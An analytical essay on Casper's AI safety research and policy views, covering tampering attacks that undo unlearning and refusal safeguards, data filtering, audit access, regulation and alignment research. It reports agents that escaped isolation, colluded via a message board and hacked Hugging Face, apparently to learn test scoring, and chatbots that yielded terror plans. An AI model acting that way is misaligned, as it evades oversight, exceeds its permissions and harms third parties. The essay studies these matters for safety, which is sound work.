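This argument seems to conflict with Casper's criticism of interpretability tools. The audits paper recommends such tools and lists them among the benefits of white-box access, but its appendix says that a detailed mechanistic understanding of the most advanced models is not yet possible.

The case for giving auditors access to a model's weights still holds because much of what they can do with the weights doesn't require explaining how the network works. For example, they can fine-tune the model or disturb its activations, and measure whether a harmful ability appears. These model tampering tests meet Casper's own standard for useful tools because they produce a result that someone can check.

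### How tampering tests compare with prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of testing in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They tried to remove biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. This gave 64 models, and they added one that other researchers had released. They attacked all 65 with five methods that search for prompts and six that alter the weights or activations.

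To compare the unlearning methods, they gave each model this score:

([B(original) − B(unlearned)] − [U(original) − U(unlearned)]) / [B(original) − B(chance)]

Here B is accuracy on four-option biology questions, so chance is 25%, and U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the biology questions and has lost no general ability. One method, representation rerouting, cut B from 0.70 to 0.26 and U by only 0.01, which gives a score of 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. Another method, TAR, reduced B almost as far but lowered U by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

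| Model | Biology accuracy | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

An auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. Every method that left the model generally useful failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights), and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples, which is very few for learning a whole subject, so most of the knowledge had probably been in the weights all along.

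Tampering results also gave some indication of how well prompts the team had not tried would work. The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks on 60 models. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that forecast the success of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

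The 64 models were far from independent tests, because they were all training snapshots from only eight methods applied to the same base model. Nine other models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, were also vulnerable to tampering, but they were too few to show whether tampering predicted the success of prompts. Fine-tuning may also overstate the danger of a closed model whose users cannot change its weights. A safety engineer might welcome that margin, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. If a model can be downloaded, its users can tamper with it themselves.

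### Keeping the knowledge out in the first place

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them removed weapons-related biology from the data.

A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the full pipeline, a small classifier selected which of the rest to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The team's strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including many harmless ones.

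The filtered models did far worse on the biology questions, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Some questions were easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version without answer options.

The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. They were mainly compared with circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting. The two approaches did about equally well against ordinary questions. But fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. This matters because many users fine-tune models for innocent reasons.

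The main limit is that a filtered model can still use information somebody gives it. Filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its training left out. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person with the same search engine could look up the information directly, which limits how much the model adds.

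They also doubted that 10,000 steps was enough, because anyone able to run a hundred could easily run thousands more. Good data might be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text did not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic.

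Later work complicates the explanation. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that perfect filtering makes the weights statistically independent of the removed documents, but this does not guarantee that the model would be slow to learn from them afterwards. In an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rewriting an unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs made it slower to learn the biology than a filtered one. Some of the measured resistance may therefore depend on how well the weights suit a particular attack. This finding does not affect the filtered models' low scores before any attack.

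Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing medical knowledge during the initial training. Their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a filtered one to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. Some evidence also suggests that filtering works better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

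### Safeguards on models anyone can download

Most open-weight models still rely on being trained to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a project that included Casper, tested 21 models against nine types of tampering. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. This limit excludes attacks that make a model agree to everything but damage it too badly for it to be much help.

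Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened. The best of these five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their results have no bearing on the findings of *Deep Ignorance*. Most of their models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were just as vulnerable.

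Few developers report testing their safeguards by tampering. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related data selection. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a tampering evaluation, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done safety work that they did not report. The paper sets out 16 open problems, including how to release models in stages and how to trace modified copies. It also reports that OpenAI tried a version of data filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

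A wider review suggests that practice has barely improved. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND paper that Casper co-wrote, proposed evaluations suited to the risks of open weights. Of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria checked, and most met none.

### Whether to release the weights

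Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the white-box access that Casper wants for auditors. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, found that researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. Che and colleagues could run their experiments because Meta had published its model weights. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure and concentrates power. It compared open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security.

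The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse. Users of open-source software generally want its security fixes, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss. The UK AI Security Institute regards the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts.

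The gap between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability is short. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. For cyber capabilities, the UK institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The institute sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

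Casper and colleagues think some models may be too dangerous to release openly even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hinder science or concentrate power, so they don't call for all models to be open or all to be closed. They are also unsure how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones. That makes tampering tests especially valuable before release, because a developer can act on the results only while it has the only copy of the model.

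### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

Outside access to closed models has changed little since the 2024 paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes this access as often black-box only and dependent on the developer's discretion, with anything deeper "highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) says external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

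How much auditors miss without deeper access depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, their number of queries and their size. Access to internals helped little in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, and more queries and larger auditors helped more. But internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in the response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one layer of activations gave most of the benefit, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. These results support Casper's argument for some tasks and suggest that auditors could sometimes accept more data or computing power in place of deeper access. However, the auditors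 only observed the models, so the study did not measure what they could have learned by fine-tuning them, and the ability to fine-tune is the strongest reason for wanting the weights.

Goyal and colleagues also describe the terms of an outside investigation at OpenAI. The company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

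## Governance, and the case against alignment research

Outside investigators see only what AI companies agree to show them, and Casper thinks this distorts both audits and the debate over regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question the demand that governments hold off regulating AI until they have strong evidence of harm. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks and can stop the proof from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence, such as internal test results, usage logs and records of incidents. Unless a law makes them share it, critics can't show harm, and opponents of such a law can cite the lack of proof as a reason not to pass it.

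The tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 used calls for evidence-based policy to delay regulation. Casper's *Smokescreen* (2025) makes a similar argument for general readers. These precedents show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, while nobody has comparably firm evidence about AI catastrophes.

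Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first AI regulations to produce evidence. They propose 15 goals, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to pursue these goals.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Casper co-wrote, covers 30 agents, or AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that most developers share little information about safety, testing or effects on society. His Harvard lab also lists among its projects the AI Observatory, a public collection of 85,633 conversational turns from people who agreed to share them. According to the Belfer Center, Anthropic's method for reporting how people use its models would have filtered out 48% of those conversations, and company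 reports give too much weight to use at work.

Companies can also be slow to report incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### The case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argues against regulating AI pre-emptively. There are good reasons to agree with him. Nobody knows which harms will matter most, so early rules may guard against the wrong ones and then be hard to repeal. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while their smaller rivals may not. Delay also harms anyone the technology would have helped.

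In a Hoover Institution interview, Philip Zelikow drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. His group did not know whether people who fear highly autonomous AI are right, so he thought the government should evaluate the threat now and be ready if it proves serious.

The arguments for waiting apply mainly to rules about what companies may build. They are weaker against requiring companies to report break-ins, because reporting takes little effort and is useful whichever risk turns out to matter. But a reporting requirement does not settle how much evidence should trigger a restriction. Without some agreement on that threshold, a company could use the need for one more study as an excuse for delay, much as the tobacco industry did.

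Governments can also ask for estimates before a disaster happens. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) point out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. They propose the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would depend heavily on the scenarios chosen, but insurers would at least have to state their assumptions.

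### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Casper's main example of what company safeguards can and can't achieve is the history of deepfakes, which he described in June 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator far better than its predecessors. The company had filtered the training data, and it screened requests, kept the model behind a closed interface and banned accounts. Casper has looked for signs that any online community regularly used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual deepfakes and found none.

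Stable Diffusion came out four months later. It was about as capable, but its developers had trained it on internet data that included a lot of pornography, and anyone could download it. Better models, new datasets and guides followed. DALL-E 2 remained well protected, but that soon made little difference to how easily people could produce such images.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with video in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. A small number of open-weight models had become the main tools for making realistic non-consensual sexual videos. They argue that developers who release such models without filtering the data or adding other safeguards contribute to foreseeable harm that they could have reduced. Websites that host models designed for abuse add to that harm. Casper also cited a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that the number of AI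 videos of child sexual abuse found by its analysts rose 26,000% in a year, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The increase is alarming, but the percentage is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small.

Casper concluded that companies cannot "make AI safe by making safe AI", because somebody else will eventually build a system with the same abilities and fewer safeguards. The deepfake case supports this for technology that is cheap to copy. It is weaker evidence about the most advanced language models, where even a few months' lead can give defenders time to prepare. The makers of Stable Diffusion could also have filtered their data, as OpenAI did. So the case supports making every developer use known safeguards as much as it supports expecting those safeguards to fail.

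### A problem that never ends

Casper set out his broader view in a 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He expects the risk from AI to rise for a while and then fall slowly, without a dramatic peak, whereas many people in AI safety imagine one dangerous period, after which humanity will either have lost control or be reasonably safe. He compares the risk to that of nuclear war, which the world survived in the 1960s but will always have to manage.

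Casper told Shapira that the chance of "doom" was between 5% and 10%, enough to make preventing it the top priority. Even a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year would add up to almost 10% over fifty years. He worries less about an AI system seizing power than about a few companies and countries using AI to accumulate it, while ordinary people lose their economic importance and come to depend on those in charge.

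If the problem has no end, the aim is to make incidents rarer and easier to survive. Casper compares this to policing, since no society expects to abolish crime. He supports an international treaty to slow or pause AI, and said that if he were dictator of the world he would happily slow its development tenfold. In practice, he wants governments to tax AI companies, place more requirements on them, limit their resources and make them liable for harm. He takes seriously the opposing argument that it is better to meet problems early, while systems are still weak, just as a climber should make mistakes close to the ground. He still thinks it better not to invite disruption.

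### Three arguments against alignment research

Casper uses "alignment" to mean making an AI system do what its creator wants. In the interview he said he would probably press a button to halt research on scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge by themselves), superalignment (aligning systems smarter than humans) and automated alignment (using AI to do alignment research). He would spare work that only removes abilities from a model, including his own attempts to make open-weight models resist tampering.

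His first argument is that alignment helps only developers who are both well-meaning and careful. It does nothing about a developer who ignores the available methods, and it gives a malicious developer a more obedient tool. Casper expects most of the danger to come from careless or malicious developers, or from how a whole industry behaves.

The second argument is that alignment research can give companies an excuse to build as fast as they like, because they can say that solving alignment will make their products safe. The public then pays less attention to whether these companies should have so much power, or should be introducing the technology at all. This is a reason to distrust the companies' publicity, but the research could still be sound, and regulators could welcome it without accepting it as a substitute for rules.

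The third argument is the most serious because it would hold even if the research worked and everyone used it honestly. It draws on the Jevons paradox. More efficient steam engines used less coal for the same work, but this made steam power cheaper, so people used more of it and total coal consumption rose. Casper thinks alignment may work the same way. If it makes powerful systems less risky to release, companies will release more of them.

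Suppose companies deploy 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and alignment research then halves the risk for each system.

| Systems deployed | Risk from each | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 78% |

If research halves the risk per system, tripling deployments raises the expected harm by half. The expected harm falls if deployments less than double. In general, if research multiplies the risk per system by *k*, expected harm rises only if deployments grow by more than a factor of 1/*k*. This assumes that each catastrophe is equally bad. If alignment also encouraged companies to release more powerful systems, expected harm could rise even if deployments did not double.

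Only the extra deployments that alignment research causes count against it. Competing companies may release their systems whether or not they are safe. If so, halting the research would leave the number of deployments unchanged and make each one more dangerous. To find out whether halting it would reduce harm, researchers would need to know why companies delayed or approved particular releases, whether new safety methods changed those decisions, and how often each system caused harm. Companies hold most of this information, so Casper's disclosure rules would help researchers test his argument.

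The evidence is mixed. RLHF made chatbots much more useful, and ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users, so one alignment method clearly increased deployment. But measuring its effect on total harm would require comparing these chatbots with ones trained some other way. More recently, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. This suggests that a company's doubts about safety can slow it down, as Casper's argument requires. But OpenAI was also under public pressure after a series of break-ins by its agents, so its own doubts may not have been the only reason.

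The exemption for removing abilities is hard to reconcile with the third argument. If tamper-resistant safeguards made open-weight models seem safer, companies might release more of them, which they could never take back. Casper can reply that a model lacking a dangerous ability is less useful to a malicious person, whereas a better-aligned one may be more useful. That answers the first argument but not the Jevons problem. Taxes and liability avoid that problem because they make deployment more expensive.

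### Whether there will be a second try

Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at about 50%, thinks people would get no second try with a superintelligence, because they could not fix a system that had already taken over the way they can fix an offensive chatbot. He also supports a pause and considers much current alignment research irrelevant to superintelligence. He still objected to a campaign against that research, partly because warning people about AI is hard enough without telling them that alignment researchers are making things worse.

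Casper had two replies. First, he thinks the world is more forgiving than Shapira believes, and that AI will take years to spread through the economy even after it can do most of the work. Second, he thinks even a sudden takeover would probably begin with somebody who had ignored known safeguards, such as a reckless company or a malicious person with an open-weight model. Shapira pointed out that the second reply does not settle the question of retries, since if one mistake is enough, it hardly matters whether a careful or a careless developer makes it.

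The second reply also assumes that careful developers will have safeguards that work. Alignment researchers doubt this. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. Irving co-wrote work with Casper on the problems of open-weight models and helped invent a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems debate and a person judges which is right.

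In their survey of RLHF, Casper and his coauthors called people's inability to judge difficult work a fundamental problem. He now believes that developers can manage AI systems well enough if they use every safeguard available, and his example is DALL-E 2. But OpenAI's staff could see what was wrong with an image by looking at it. They may not be able to do the same with a long piece of research by a system that knows more than they do, so success with an image generator is weak evidence that developers could manage a superintelligence.

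Casper's two wishes also depend on each other. A world that slowed AI tenfold could perhaps do without alignment research for a while. If governments refused to slow it and alignment researchers stopped work anyway, companies would keep building more powerful systems with weaker methods of controlling them. Casper said a treaty was not yet politically realistic, which is a reason to secure the slowdown before stopping alignment research.

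### Were the 2026 break-ins foreseeable?

Casper believes most failures are avoidable lapses, partly because of three incidents in 2025 and early 2026. GPT-4o flattered its users, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let people make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. He argued that researchers had understood the causes by the end of 2023 and that simple measures would have prevented all three. None involved an agent pursuing a complicated task. He expected carelessness or malice to cause 10 or 100 catastrophes for every one caused by a careful developer's honest mistake.

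The break-ins that became public over the following months were different. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

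Parts of this fit Casper's account. Researchers had long known about reward hacking, and isolating a dangerous program is basic computer security. Blanchette and Vaast call for more anticipatory thinking in the testing and governance of agents in *Cyber attacks?*. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An allegation doesn't settle the question, though.

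Casper could name a simple fix for the 2025 failures, but a developer may foresee a kind of failure without knowing how to prevent it. Better isolation might have contained the agents in July, but it would not have removed their willingness to attack somebody else's systems for a better score. That was a failure of alignment in Casper's own sense, because the agents were not doing what their creator wanted. Pazzanese reports that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems in 2026. If so many leading developers had trouble controlling their agents, alignment research is useful to more than a few unusually responsible companies. The incidents don't undermine Casper's argument that alignment research may increase deployment, but they make his argument that it addresses only a small part of the risk look weaker.

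### A pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

A pre-mortem asks people to imagine that something has gone wrong and work out why. In October 2026, Casper and three co-authors published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center. They consider attacks using cyber, biological or chemical weapons that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper told Pazzanese that they took these thresholds from AI laws, which use similar ones to define a critical incident or risk. He also said recent events had not motivated the project.

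The authors focus on mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and make nine falsifiable predictions. One is that the first major attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. They conclude that the choices companies and governments are making now will largely determine what happens, and that companies still have time to reduce the danger if they act decisively. If an attack happens anyway, Casper hopes the paper will help governments learn from it quickly enough to prevent a second.

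The prediction about models is harder to disprove than it sounds. It covers every open-weight model, and if a closed model were used in an attack, people would tend to call its safeguards poor because they had failed. A fair test would require someone to judge the safeguards beforehand. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for the US Congress, has begun doing this. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), it reported in November that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If that is enough to count all four as poorly safeguarded, the prediction rules out very little.

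CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that AI will change terrorism gradually, as extremists make opportunistic use of commercial and open-source tools. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, has interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her they began using AI years ago. A major attack could still happen if adoption is gradual, but it would be harder to attribute to AI. Investigators would need to establish what the attackers got from a model that they could not have found elsewhere, and if the model was closed, its developer would hold the records.
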